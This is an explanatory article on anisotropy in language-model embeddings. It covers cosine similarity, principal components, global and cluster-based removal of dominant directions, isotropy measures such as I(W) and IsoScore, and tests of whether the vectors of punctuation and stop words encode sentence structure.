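# Punctuation, stop words and the dominant directions of contextual embeddings

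## Contextual embeddings and how their similarity is measured

A contextual embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a language model computes for one word or punctuation mark in a particular text. Search engines, clustering tools and researchers compare these vectors as a proxy for comparing meanings, and treat passages whose vectors are close together as related. This works only if the largest differences between vectors reflect differences in meaning, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. In many language models, the vectors vary far more along a few directions than along all the others. A large part of any text also consists of commas, full stops and words such as "the" and "of", which have little meaning but still get vectors.

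### From a token to its vector

A model first splits a text into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, so "A man is crying." has five tokens, including the full stop. Much of the research on embeddings uses BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has one starting vector, which in BERT is 768 numbers long. The model adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The result doesn't yet depend on the surrounding text, so every full stop in tenth place has the same vector.

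Context enters in the layers, of which BERT has twelve. The central operation in each layer is attention, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, boil it down to a weighted sum:

aᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + αᵢ₃x₃ + …

Here x₁, x₂, … are the vectors of the text's tokens as they enter the layer, and aᵢ is the result for token i. The weights α add up to one, and αᵢⱼ is larger when the vectors of tokens i and j match better. A real model first multiplies the vectors by matrices learned in training, and computes several such sums in parallel with different matrices. The layer then adds the outcome to the token's incoming vector, runs the total through a small network, and passes the result to the next layer. The textbook's example is the word "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". A useful vector for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" here, and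 would draw more on "road" if the last word were "wide".

The model computes vectors for punctuation marks the same way it does for words. After one layer, the vector of the full stop in "A man is crying." contains some of the vectors for "man" and "crying". The second layer mixes these already mixed vectors again. By the last layer, two full stops from different sentences can have quite different vectors.

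### Encoders and decoders

Models differ in which tokens the sum may include, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in detail in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. In an encoder, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, the sum covers the whole text, including later tokens. This suits the training task, which is to fill in hidden words. BERT also puts a special token before every text and another after each sentence, and these tokens have their own vectors.

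A decoder, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 or the models behind today's chatbots, learns to predict the next token, so the sum for token i stops at i itself. The vector for the opening "A" of "A man is crying." therefore depends only on that token, and in GPT-2 it is exactly the same as the vector for an "A" that opens any other text. Only the vector for the full stop, the last of the five tokens, can depend on the whole sentence.

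*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) showed how averaging a decoder's token vectors can mislead. In "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings", the first three words have identical vectors because a decoder processes each token without access to later ones. An average over all tokens therefore overstates how similar the sentences are. On test sentences that GPT-4 wrote to this design, the decoder Mistral-7B did poorly at identifying which of two candidates was closer in meaning to a third sentence. It did well when the researchers fed in each sentence twice and averaged over only the second copy.

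### Cosine, distance, neighbours and averages

Two measures of closeness are in common use. Cosine similarity compares directions:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The dot product x · y multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the products. ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line gap between two points:

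d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank the same pairs of vectors differently. Let x = (3, 4), y = (4, 3) and z = (6, 8). The cosine of x and y is 24/25, or 0.96, and their distance is about 1.4. The cosine of x and z is 1, because z points the same way as x, but their distance is 5, because z is twice as long.

The nearest neighbour of a vector x is whichever other vector v in the collection comes closest:

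NN(x) = the v with the largest cos(x, v), or with the smallest d(x, v)

In the example, the nearest neighbour of x is z by cosine and y by distance. A nearest-neighbour test usually counts how many of the several vectors closest to x share some property with it.

To compare sentences, one needs a single vector for each. Mean pooling takes the average of the token vectors h₁ to hₙ:

s = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

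A sentence vector can be made by averaging the vectors of the sentence's tokens, so three tokens with the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (8, 2) give (5, 3). Each token counts once, whether it is a noun or a comma, but longer vectors have more influence on the average. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes two conventions for BERT, which are averaging and taking the vector of the special token at the front. Averaging works better. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) correlated cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity and got 54.81 (out of 100) for the average and 29.19 for the front token. Neither beat an average of GloVe vectors, an older kind that ignores context.

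With decoders, some practitioners use the last token's vector instead, because it is the only one that can depend on the whole text. In an ordinary sentence, the last token is a full stop. The method stopped working well when Springer and colleagues appended one random token to each of their test sentences.

### Variance and principal components

Cosines and distances compare vectors two at a time. Principal components describe the shape of a whole cloud of them. Pick a direction, that is, a vector u of length one. Subtract the mean m of all n vectors from each, and measure how far each remainder reaches along u. The average of the squared results is the variance along u:

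V(u) = [(u · (x₁ − m))² + … + (u · (xₙ − m))²] / n

The first principal component is the direction along which the embeddings have the largest variance. Each later component is the direction of largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the first few components account for a disproportionate share of the total variance, they are the dominant directions.

Whether a cloud of points is off-centre is separate from whether it is stretched. For example, the points (7, 10), (13, 10), (10, 9) and (10, 11) have a mean of (10, 10). Their variance is 4.5 along the horizontal and 0.5 along the vertical, so the first principal component is horizontal and accounts for 90% of the total variance. Every pair of points has a cosine above 0.95 because the whole cloud lies far from the origin in one direction. Subtracting the mean leaves no pair with a positive cosine, but the horizontal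 component still accounts for 90% of the variance.

### Random words with high cosines

Anisotropy is the uneven spread of vectors over directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier model that uses a recurrent network instead of attention. He ran sentences from the semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets through each model and, for each layer, averaged the cosines between randomly chosen words from different contexts. The average would be zero if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions, but it was above zero in every layer that used context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

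The blog post *GPT-2's Anisotropic Antics* compares GPT-2's mean-pooled vectors for "Cooking mushrooms in a pot is hard." and a sentence about speculation and evolutionary change. Their cosine similarity is above 0.96 in most layers and 0.998 in the last. It is even higher when "abcdef" replaces the second sentence.

A raw cosine therefore means little until one knows what unrelated words score in the same layer. Ethayarajh's own example is a word whose vectors have an average cosine of 0.95 across contexts. In an even space that word hardly changes with context. In a space where random words average 0.99, its occurrences are less alike than strangers. He accordingly subtracted the random-word average from his measurements. The main one was self-similarity, the average cosine between all pairs of occurrences of the same word:

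SelfSim(w) = the average of cos(wⱼ, wₖ) over all pairs of different contexts j and k

Stop words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarity in every layer, so their vectors are among the most dependent on context. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in matters more than the number of its meanings. That is plausible, but low self-similarity shows only that the vectors of "the" change a great deal from sentence to sentence. It doesn't show what they change with, which could be the topic, the grammar, the neighbouring word or the position in the text.

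The cosines are so high largely because the cloud is off-centre, as in the four-point example. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the average vector of each vocabulary entry in GPT-2 and in Google's Gemma-2. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, these averages are typically about 0.8 times as far from the centre of the cloud as the centre is from the origin. In the last layer the ratio is 0.3. If the deviations from the centre are at right angles to the centre vector and to one another, a ratio of r implies a cosine of 1/(1 + r²), which gives 0.61 for the early and middle layers and 0.92 for the last. These figures are fairly close to what Ethayarajh found, though the calculation is rough because single occurrences scatter more widely than averages do.

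The problem persists in newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran text in ten languages through 21 models. In the six that they present as representative, the mean cosine of random pairs lay between 0.86 and 0.99. Their results also distinguish the off-centre cloud from the stretched one. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both have a mean cosine of 0.99, but their clouds have very different shapes. In the layer singled out for each model, two principal components hold 98% of Qwen3-8B's variance, while OPT-6.7B needs 3,477 to reach the same share.

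The numbers also depend on which vectors are compared. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared prompts using only the last token of each and found average cosines of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, against 0.8 in Pythia. Models trained specifically to produce text embeddings vary about as much. Among those in *Sticking to the Mean* (2025), the average cosine between vocabulary tokens ranged from 0.26 to 0.81.

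A low average cosine does not guarantee that vectors are spread evenly across directions, either. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, found that GPT-2's vectors spread out along a line once they were clustered and centred within each cluster. When points lie along a line on both sides of the origin, their cosines average near zero even though almost all their variation is in one direction. Rajaee and Pilehvar therefore preferred a different isotropy score. Cai, Huang, Bian and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, had argued that the space is isotropic within clusters.

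### Two sentences with one pattern

If a few directions dominate, the harm to comparisons of meaning depends on what those directions encode. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring worry that the geometry researchers look at may largely reflect syntax and word frequency. Rajaee and Pilehvar had earlier claimed, more specifically, that the dominant directions of punctuation and stop words carry information about sentence structure. They illustrated this with two sentences from an STS benchmark, "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing."

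The sentences share a pattern but not much else, and people give little weight to the pattern when they rate how similar such pairs are in meaning. In MTEB's *STSBenchmark.v2*, a cleaned-up version of the same benchmark, "A man is fishing." and "A man is exercising." score 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, even though they also share a subject.

Mean pooling gives every token equal weight. In "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing.", three of the five tokens ("A", "is" and the full stop) are function words or punctuation, so they make up 60% of the average. Suppose these three have the vector (1, 0, 0) in both sentences, "man" and "crying" have (0, 1, 0), and "woman" and "dancing" have (0, 0, 1). The content words of one sentence are then orthogonal to those of the other, but the sentence vectors are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4), and their cosine is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. If "A", "is"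 and the full stop instead took on the vectors of the content words around them, the cosine would be 0. Attention allows either outcome, at least for tokens that can attend to the content words, so measurements are needed to tell which one a real model comes closer to.

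## How dominant directions are found and removed

To find out what the dominant directions encode, researchers delete them and see which vectors end up close together. The older of the two main procedures treats all the vectors as a single group. The newer one divides them into clusters first, and Rajaee and Pilehvar base their claim about punctuation and stop words on it.

### Global removal

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, devised global removal for static word vectors such as GloVe and word2vec, which give a word the same vector in every text. They noticed that these vectors share a large mean and a few dominant directions, and they deleted both. For a vector x in a collection with mean m, the procedure is:

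1. Subtract the mean, which leaves x − m.
2. Find the first D principal components u₁, u₂, … of the centred collection.
3. Subtract whatever part of x − m lies along each of them.

x′ = (x − m) − [u₁ · (x − m)] u₁ − [u₂ · (x − m)] u₂ − …

The sum has D such terms, and the new vector x′ is at right angles to all D deleted components.

Subtracting the same vector m from x and y can change their cosine a great deal, but it leaves the distance between them unchanged because m cancels. Deleting components changes both. The squared distance falls by the squared difference between x and y along each deleted component, so the distance shrinks a lot for pairs that differ mainly along the dominant directions and very little for pairs that differ in other ways.

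Mu and Viswanath suggest deleting about one component per hundred dimensions, or three for 300-dimensional vectors. They computed the components over the vocabulary, counting each word once, so "the" had no more weight than a rare word. The top two components still correlated with word frequency.

### Removal within clusters

Earlier studies had found that contextual embeddings form separate clusters for parts of speech, for entities such as nationalities and dates, and for different senses of one word. Rajaee and Pilehvar argued that these clusters need not share their dominant directions. Full stops may vary widely along a direction that matters little among verbs, and a principal component analysis of all the embeddings together can miss such a direction.

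Their procedure therefore starts with k-means, a clustering method. K-means places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The procedure then applies global removal to each cluster separately, with the same formula except that m is the mean of the cluster that contains x, and u₁, u₂, … are the principal components of that cluster.

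Rajaee and Pilehvar tried values from 5 to 30 for both the number of clusters and the number of components to delete, and kept the settings that worked best on the development set of the STS benchmark. They tuned global removal on the same data.

| Model | Clusters | Components deleted in each cluster | Components deleted in global removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| BERT | 27 | 12 | 15 |
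| RoBERTa | 27 | 12 | 25 |

These numbers are well above the seven or eight that Mu and Viswanath's rule of thumb would give for 768-dimensional vectors. GPT-2's 30 is also the largest value in the search range, so the best value may be higher. More important, the number of directions to delete was chosen using people's ratings of similarity in meaning, so the later gains on similarity benchmarks come from a procedure tuned to agree with such ratings.

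Cluster-based removal is also more flexible than the table suggests. The procedure removes 12 components from each BERT vector instead of 15, but it estimates 27 means and 324 components across the 27 clusters. Centring also affects distances. Subtracting the same mean from every vector leaves distances unchanged, but subtracting a different mean from each cluster removes the gap between clusters, even before the procedure deletes any component.

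### Why frequent tokens weigh heavily

With static embeddings, Mu and Viswanath's procedure uses one vector for each word in the vocabulary, but with contextual embeddings it uses one for each occurrence of a token. A text with a thousand full stops therefore contributes a thousand vectors for the full stop, and perhaps only one for a less common word such as "mushroom".

The law of total covariance shows how much this matters. Call each distinct entry in the vocabulary a token type. Let pₜ be the share of all tokens that belong to type t, mₜ the mean of that type's vectors, and Vₜ(u) their variance around mₜ along a direction u. The variance of the whole collection along u is then

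V(u) = Σₜ pₜ Vₜ(u) + Σₜ pₜ [u · (mₜ − m)]²

The first sum is the spread within types, and the second is the spread between their means. For static vectors, the first sum is zero because all occurrences of a word have the same vector. For contextual embeddings, each type adds its internal spread, multiplied by its share of the tokens, to the first sum.

Suppose full stops make up 6% of a text and "mushroom" 0.01%. If both have the same variance along u, the full stops contribute 600 times as much to the first sum. "Mushroom" would need 600 times the variance to match them, so its vectors would have to spread about 24 times as widely along u.

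Ethayarajh found that, in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, one fixed vector per word could explain on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual vectors. Stop words have low self-similarity, meaning their vectors are among those that vary most with context. They also make up a large share of the tokens, and the leading principal components tend to lie along directions where the product of a word's token share and the variation within the word is large.

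The same formula applies inside a cluster if the shares are counted within that cluster. If k-means puts most of the full stops in a cluster of their own, their share there is close to one, the second sum is close to zero, and the first component is roughly the direction along which full stops differ most from one another. Rajaee and Pilehvar report that most of their clusters contained punctuation.

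All this concerns weight and does not show what the dominant directions encode. A token's weight depends on the size of its values as well as its frequency, so a rare token with enormous values can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, as happens with massive activations in some models.

### Four vectors

A small example shows what deletion does when the largest direction happens to encode structure. Take four sentence vectors with two coordinates. The first coordinate depends only on the sentence's structure and the second only on its topic:

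- (4, 1) and (4, −1) share one structure and differ in topic.
- (−4, 1) and (−4, −1) share the other structure and also differ in topic.

The mean is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The variance is 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first axis is the first principal component and accounts for 94% of the total variance. Removing it leaves the vectors (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

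| Compared with (4, 1) | Cosine before | Cosine after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −1), same structure | 0.88 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−4, 1), same topic | −0.88 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Before the deletion, the nearest neighbour of (4, 1) is the sentence with the same structure. Afterwards, it is the sentence on the same topic, which now has an identical vector.

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance alone, so the first component does not necessarily capture structure. If topic accounted for more variance, deleting the first component would erase topic and leave vectors that differ only in structure, making a search for similar texts worse. If the first component mixed topic and structure, deleting it would remove some of each. An improvement on a similarity benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence about what the deleted directions encode, since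 removing anything that people ignore when they rate meaning would produce a gain.

In cluster-based removal with k = 2, the best division of the same four vectors is by structure, because (4, 1) and (4, −1) are close together. Subtracting the cluster means, (4, 0) and (−4, 0), removes the structural axis and leaves only topic variation within each cluster. Deleting one component per cluster would then reduce all four vectors to zero.

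Real clusters have hundreds of dimensions, so they can lose a few, and tuning on human ratings guards against deleting too much. But the example shows that clustering and centring can produce much of the effect usually credited to deleting components.

### The isotropy score I(W)

Rajaee and Pilehvar wanted to know whether removal also makes the space more even. They used a score from Mu and Viswanath, which starts from a sum over all n vectors wᵢ in a collection W:

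F(u) = exp(u · w₁) + exp(u · w₂) + … + exp(u · wₙ)

In an even cloud, F(u) is about the same for every direction u. The score compares the smallest value with the largest:

I(W) = min F(u) / max F(u)

A score of 1 means the space is isotropic, and a score near 0 means it is anisotropic. There are infinitely many directions to check, so researchers usually check only the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are the principal components computed without subtracting the mean. Among static vectors, global removal raised word2vec's score from 0.7 to 0.95 and GloVe's from 0.065 to 0.6.

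In the four-vector example, F is 109.2 along the first axis and 6.2 along the second, so I(W) is about 0.06. Deleting the first axis lowers the first value to 4, leaves the second at 6.2, and raises I(W) to 0.65.

Rajaee and Pilehvar first measured the effect of clustering and centring contextual embeddings without removing any dominant directions. They used each model's last layer and the development set of the STS benchmark, and averaged the results over five runs.

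| Treatment | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| Centring, no clusters | 2.5 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 clusters, each centred | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 9 clusters, each centred | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 clusters, each centred | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

BERT and RoBERTa became steadily more isotropic as the number of clusters grew. Rajaee and Pilehvar call the resulting spaces "almost isotropic", but BERT's score of 0.26 is low for that description. GPT-2's score stayed very close to zero throughout.

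Deleting components made the larger difference for GPT-2. On the STS benchmark, GPT-2 scored 0.51 after global removal and 0.70 after cluster-based removal, BERT scored 0.58 and 0.73, and RoBERTa scored 0.88 and 0.90. Cluster-based removal gave higher scores for all three models on all seven similarity datasets. The gap was sometimes wide, as on STS 2014, where GPT-2 scored 0.05 after global removal and 0.47 after cluster-based removal.

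GPT-2's tiny raw scores are only a rough measure of its shape, because F is a sum of exponentials and its largest terms far outweigh the rest. A single vector that reaches 400 units along one component is enough to produce a ratio of roughly e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Across the seven datasets, GPT-2's raw score ranged from about 10⁻¹⁷⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰⁵.

### The disagreement over GPT-2

For GPT-2, these results contradicted the claim in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that embeddings are isotropic within clusters. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspected that the measure of isotropy caused the disagreement. Cai and colleagues had subtracted each cluster's mean, averaged the cosines between its vectors, and taken an average near zero as a sign of isotropy. But points along a line, such as GPT-2's, also give an average near zero.

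The problem goes beyond lines. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

0 = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ

If all n vectors have the same length, dividing by the squared length gives an average cosine of exactly −1/(n − 1) over all pairs. This is −1/3 for the four vectors above and about −0.001 for a cluster of a thousand. The average doesn't depend on the cluster's shape, so it is the same for a line, a flat disc and a ball.

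This result need not hold for vectors of unequal length. For example, ten points at −1 on a line and one at 10 have a mean of zero, but 45 of the 55 pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other ten have −1, so the average is 0.64. The centred cosine therefore mostly measures lopsidedness. It can't show that the variance is spread evenly over directions, which isotropy requires when the concern is dominant components. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* itself mentions "low dimensional manifolds" in its abstract, and points that fill only a few dimensions can't have their variance spread evenly over all 768.

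The centred cosine is still used. Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026), in *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, applied it to the embeddings of 2,168 invoices. With a small Sentence-BERT model, the average cosine within a k-means cluster was 0.71 before centring and −0.015 after it. With the invoices grouped by accounting category instead, the average fell from 0.48 to 0.003. They concluded that the clusters are almost perfectly isotropic and that both groupings account for the anisotropy equally well. But the arithmetic above suggests another explanation, that nearly any grouping would bring the average close to zero.

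Their other model, DeBERTa, shows the difficulty more clearly. Seven of its 768 dimensions held 80% of the variance in the averaged token vectors, yet the centred cosine was 0.002. The count of seven doesn't establish the shape of each cluster because it describes the whole set of invoices, and the cosine doesn't establish it either.

GPT-2 also comes in four sizes, and their embedding spaces differ. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) compared the output vectors of the tokens in "Cambridge is a beautiful city." and found cosine similarities above 0.90 in the small and medium versions, whereas the vectors in the two larger versions were spread out. Machina and Mercer, in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, likewise identified the large Pythia models as isotropic. A result for the small GPT-2 therefore doesn't carry over to the larger versions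 or to decoders in general.

### IsoScore

I(W) also has faults. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argued that isotropy is strictly a property of the covariance matrix, so a cloud is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever its centre lies. From this definition they derived six tests for measures of isotropy. I(W) failed four of them. It changed when they moved, rescaled or rotated the cloud, and it did not track the number of dimensions in use. In the rotation test, the cloud's score rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after a turn of 120 degrees. The average cosine passed only the rotation test.

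I(W) changes with the length of the vectors, even when their directions stay the same. Doubling the four vectors to (8, 2), (8, −2) and so on leaves every cosine unchanged but lowers I(W) from 0.06 to 0.0025. Shrinking any cloud of vectors towards the origin moves I(W) towards 1. Deleting the largest components also shortens the vectors, so some of the rise in I(W) after removal would occur even if the remaining variance were unevenly spread.

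Rudman and colleagues proposed a replacement that uses only the variances λ₁ to λₙ along the n principal components. Their formula involves several normalisations, but it simplifies to two lines:

k = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

k is roughly the number of dimensions across which the cloud's variance is evenly spread. If all the variance lies along one direction, k is 1 and the IsoScore is 0. If the variance is equal in all n directions, k is n and the score is 1. Moving, rotating or rescaling the cloud doesn't change the score.

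Removing the first axis from the four vectors moves the two scores in opposite directions. Before removal, the variances are 16 and 1, k is 1.12 and the IsoScore is 0.12. Afterwards only one direction has any variance, so the IsoScore falls to 0, while I(W) rises from 0.06 to 0.65. The IsoScore falls because the example has only two dimensions. With 768 dimensions, removing 12 lowers the highest possible IsoScore by less than 0.02, and removing a few oversized variances will normally raise k. Still, a high I(W) after removal doesn't prove that variance is spread evenly across the space.

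The same caution applies to the table of clustering results. Centring BERT's vectors without clustering them raised I(W) about 200-fold, from 0.00005 to 0.010, but it can't have changed the IsoScore, because subtracting one mean from every vector leaves the variances as they were. Centring each cluster separately does change the shape of the cloud, because it removes the second sum in the covariance formula, with clusters in place of token types.

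Rudman and colleagues then repeated Cai and colleagues' set-up with GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT, on Wikipedia text. Every model had an IsoScore below 0.18, equivalent to using fewer than 140 of 768 dimensions evenly. GPT and GPT-2 used about one dimension. The score didn't fall noticeably in the deeper layers, contrary to earlier results based on average cosines. This supports Rajaee and Pilehvar's view that GPT-2's embeddings are extremely stretched, but it doesn't settle the original dispute, because Rudman and colleagues scored whole layers rather than single clusters.

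### Whether an even space is worth having

Clusters are a source of anisotropy. The means of 27 clusters can differ along at most 26 directions, so the variance between them occupies only a small part of a 768-dimensional space. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, concluded more generally that strict isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, is incompatible with clusters and conflicts with training a linear classifier. A classifier relies on different kinds of text lying apart, and centring every cluster on the origin removes that separation to spread the embeddings more evenly.

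Attempts to enforce isotropy during training have had poor results. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, tested three methods on language understanding, translation and summarisation, and none gave consistent gains. The most forceful one, which evens out the strength of the directions in a model's output matrix, raised an isotropy measure from 0.88 to its maximum of 1.00 in an English–Romanian translation model, but translation quality fell from 26.2 to 22.9 on the BLEU scale, which scores overlap with human translations. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) used a training method based on IsoScore that can raise or lower isotropy. Lowering it improved performance on most of the tasks and models tested.

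Some evidence from outside language is contrary. Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, found that forecasting models made smaller errors on datasets where their centred cosine within clusters was closer to zero. In a small model they trained, the cosine was 0.000002 on a linear dataset and 0.12 on random noise, where the errors were far larger. Random noise is hard to forecast whatever the shape of the embedding space, so much of the correlation may come from the data.

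These results come from changing a model in training, so they don't rule out that deleting directions afterwards improves comparisons of meaning. But they make it unlikely that evenness itself explains any improvement. More likely, the deleted directions held information irrelevant to the comparison, but checking this requires looking at what the vectors share along those directions.

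## The nearest-neighbour test on sentences with the same structure

To learn what the dominant directions of punctuation and stop words encode, Rajaee and Pilehvar needed sentences with the same grammar but different meanings. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had already generated such sentences for *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*. Rajaee and Pilehvar checked how often the vectors closest to that of, for example, a full stop came from sentences with the same structure, and whether this happened less often after they removed the dominant directions. The meaning of the result depends a good deal on how the sentences were generated.

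### Building a structural group

Ravfogel and colleagues started each group with a sentence from Wikipedia and had BERT rewrite it one word at a time:

1. Hide the first word and let BERT guess it from the rest of the sentence.
2. Pick one of BERT's 30 most likely guesses at random, provided it has the same part of speech as the original.
3. Put the new word into the sentence, move on to the next word, and repeat.

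They kept a few dozen words, mostly function words, the same in every variant. One group begins with "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established". Its variants include "When a travel document is acquired, a settlement is declared" and one in which the winning bid in an auction creates a winner. BERT replaces the words one at a time, so its later predictions depend on the earlier ones and the sentence drifts away from its original subject.

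The only grammatical annotation the method uses is parts of speech, and Ravfogel and colleagues saw no major differences when they dropped it. They relied on BERT's substitutions to preserve the grammar, for instance by not replacing a verb that has no object with one that needs an object. They were less sure that the substitutions would preserve subtler distinctions, such as the one between "seem" and "want" before an infinitive.

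They judged the average variant to be grammatical and similar in structure to the original, but some of the printed examples are neither. A sentence containing "we're not proposing to give rollbackers the reviewer right" became "we're not getting to detroit wants the boat paid". The procedure guarantees only that the sentences in a group have the same number of words and the same exempted words in the same places. The exempted words can make up a large part of the sentence. In the group that starts from "the structure is privately owned by the lake-hanford family of aurora", 12 of the sentence's 21 words and punctuation marks are identical in all five variants.

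### Neighbours of content words

Ravfogel and colleagues wanted a transformation f that keeps a vector's structural information and discards the word's meaning. After the transformation, "networks" in "Neural networks are interesting" should be close to "syrup" in "Maple syrup is delicious", because both are subjects. It should be further from "networks" in "I study neural networks", where the word is an object.

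They made f a single linear layer that turns 2,048 numbers into 75, and trained it on pairs of words. The difference f(x) − f(y) represents the pair x and y. Let A be such a difference, P the difference for the same two positions in another sentence of the group, and N the most similar difference from any other group in the training batch. With d as one minus the cosine, the training minimises

loss = exp d(A, P) / [exp d(A, P) + exp d(A, N)]

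which falls when P moves closer to A or N moves away.

They then tested f on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, without any generated variants. For each of 400,000 content words, they found the closest vector by cosine and recorded what the two words had in common.

| Shared with the nearest neighbour | ELMo before | ELMo after | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject or object | 58.0% | 69.9% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
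| Grammatical relation of the word it depends on | 47.3% | 60.3% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| Complete path to the top of the parse tree | 16.6% | 25.3% | 14.6% | 22.1% |
| The word itself | 73.6% | 28.4% | 82.9% | 31.9% |

Before the transformation, BERT's nearest neighbour is another occurrence of the same word in 83% of cases (last row). Many words usually have the same grammatical role, so some of the agreement in the other rows arises because the neighbour is the same word. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this by keeping only the parts of speech with the most varied grammatical roles. Agreement on the grammatical relation then fell from 54.9% to 47.8% for BERT's original vectors, but only from 68.1% to 65.2% for the transformed ones.

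They also trained a transformation on an ELMo with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Its nearest neighbours still shared a grammatical relation 46.1% of the time, about two thirds of the figure for the trained ELMo. Such percentages are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline like this one.

As a side experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a parser on small numbers of sentences and gave it either the full ELMo vectors, the first 75 principal components, or the 75 learned dimensions. With 50 training sentences the parser scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.61 respectively, and with 500 it scored 0.82, 0.79 and 0.83. The researchers had doubted that structure was the most salient information in the vectors, and reasoned that the principal components would do well if it were. They concluded that the components lose important information, which is true for the larger training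 sets. On the smaller ones, though, 75 components out of 2,048 did about as well as the full vectors, so the components must contain a lot of structural information. The learned dimensions still did better at every size, which suggests that the directions of largest variance aren't the ones that represent structure best.

None of this settles the question for punctuation and stop words, because Ravfogel and colleagues left function words out of their neighbour evaluation and the parser experiment used all kinds of words together.

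### Full stops, commas, "the" and "of"

The nearest neighbour of a content word is usually another occurrence of the same word. Rajaee and Pilehvar tested which occurrences of a single token are close together. They picked 200 groups, each containing six sentences with the same structure, and calculated the percentage of nearest neighbours that came from the same group. They tested the full stop and the comma, which are the most frequent punctuation marks, and "the" and "of", which Ethayarajh had found to be among the words that vary most with context. They ran the test on GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, before and after cluster-based removal.

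Removing the dominant directions lowered the percentage. Rajaee and Pilehvar concluded that the vectors of punctuation and stop words are biased towards structural and syntactic information, and that the improvement on similarity benchmarks comes partly from weakening this bias.

How large a percentage is impressive depends on the chance rate. Suppose a token occurs once in each of the 1,200 sentences. Any one of its vectors then has 1,199 possible neighbours, five of which are in the same group, so a random neighbour comes from the same group 5/1,199 of the time, or about 0.4%. More generally, for a group that contributes c of the N vectors,

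chance rate = (c − 1) / (N − 1)

Not every sentence has an "of" or a comma. If only half of the groups contain "of", its chance rate is 5/599, or 0.8%. The sentence about the privately owned structure has three occurrences of "the". If every sentence had three, the rate would be 17/3,599, or 0.5%, and two of the 17 same-group vectors would come from the same sentence as the vector being tested. Those two are likely to be close to it for reasons unrelated to a shared pattern, so a careful version of the test would leave them out.

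The chance rate is therefore below 1% under any of these assumptions. The highest possible score depends on how many neighbours one counts. With one occurrence per sentence, it is 100% for five neighbours but 50% for ten, because there are only five group members to find. Rajaee and Pilehvar do not state the number of neighbours or the distance measure, so their percentages are difficult to compare with those of any other test.

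### The replication

In *[Re] A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2022), an independent team reproduced all the experiments. It used the original code for cluster-based removal, which it checked against its own version, and rebuilt the experiments from the published descriptions and many e-mails with Rajaee and Pilehvar.

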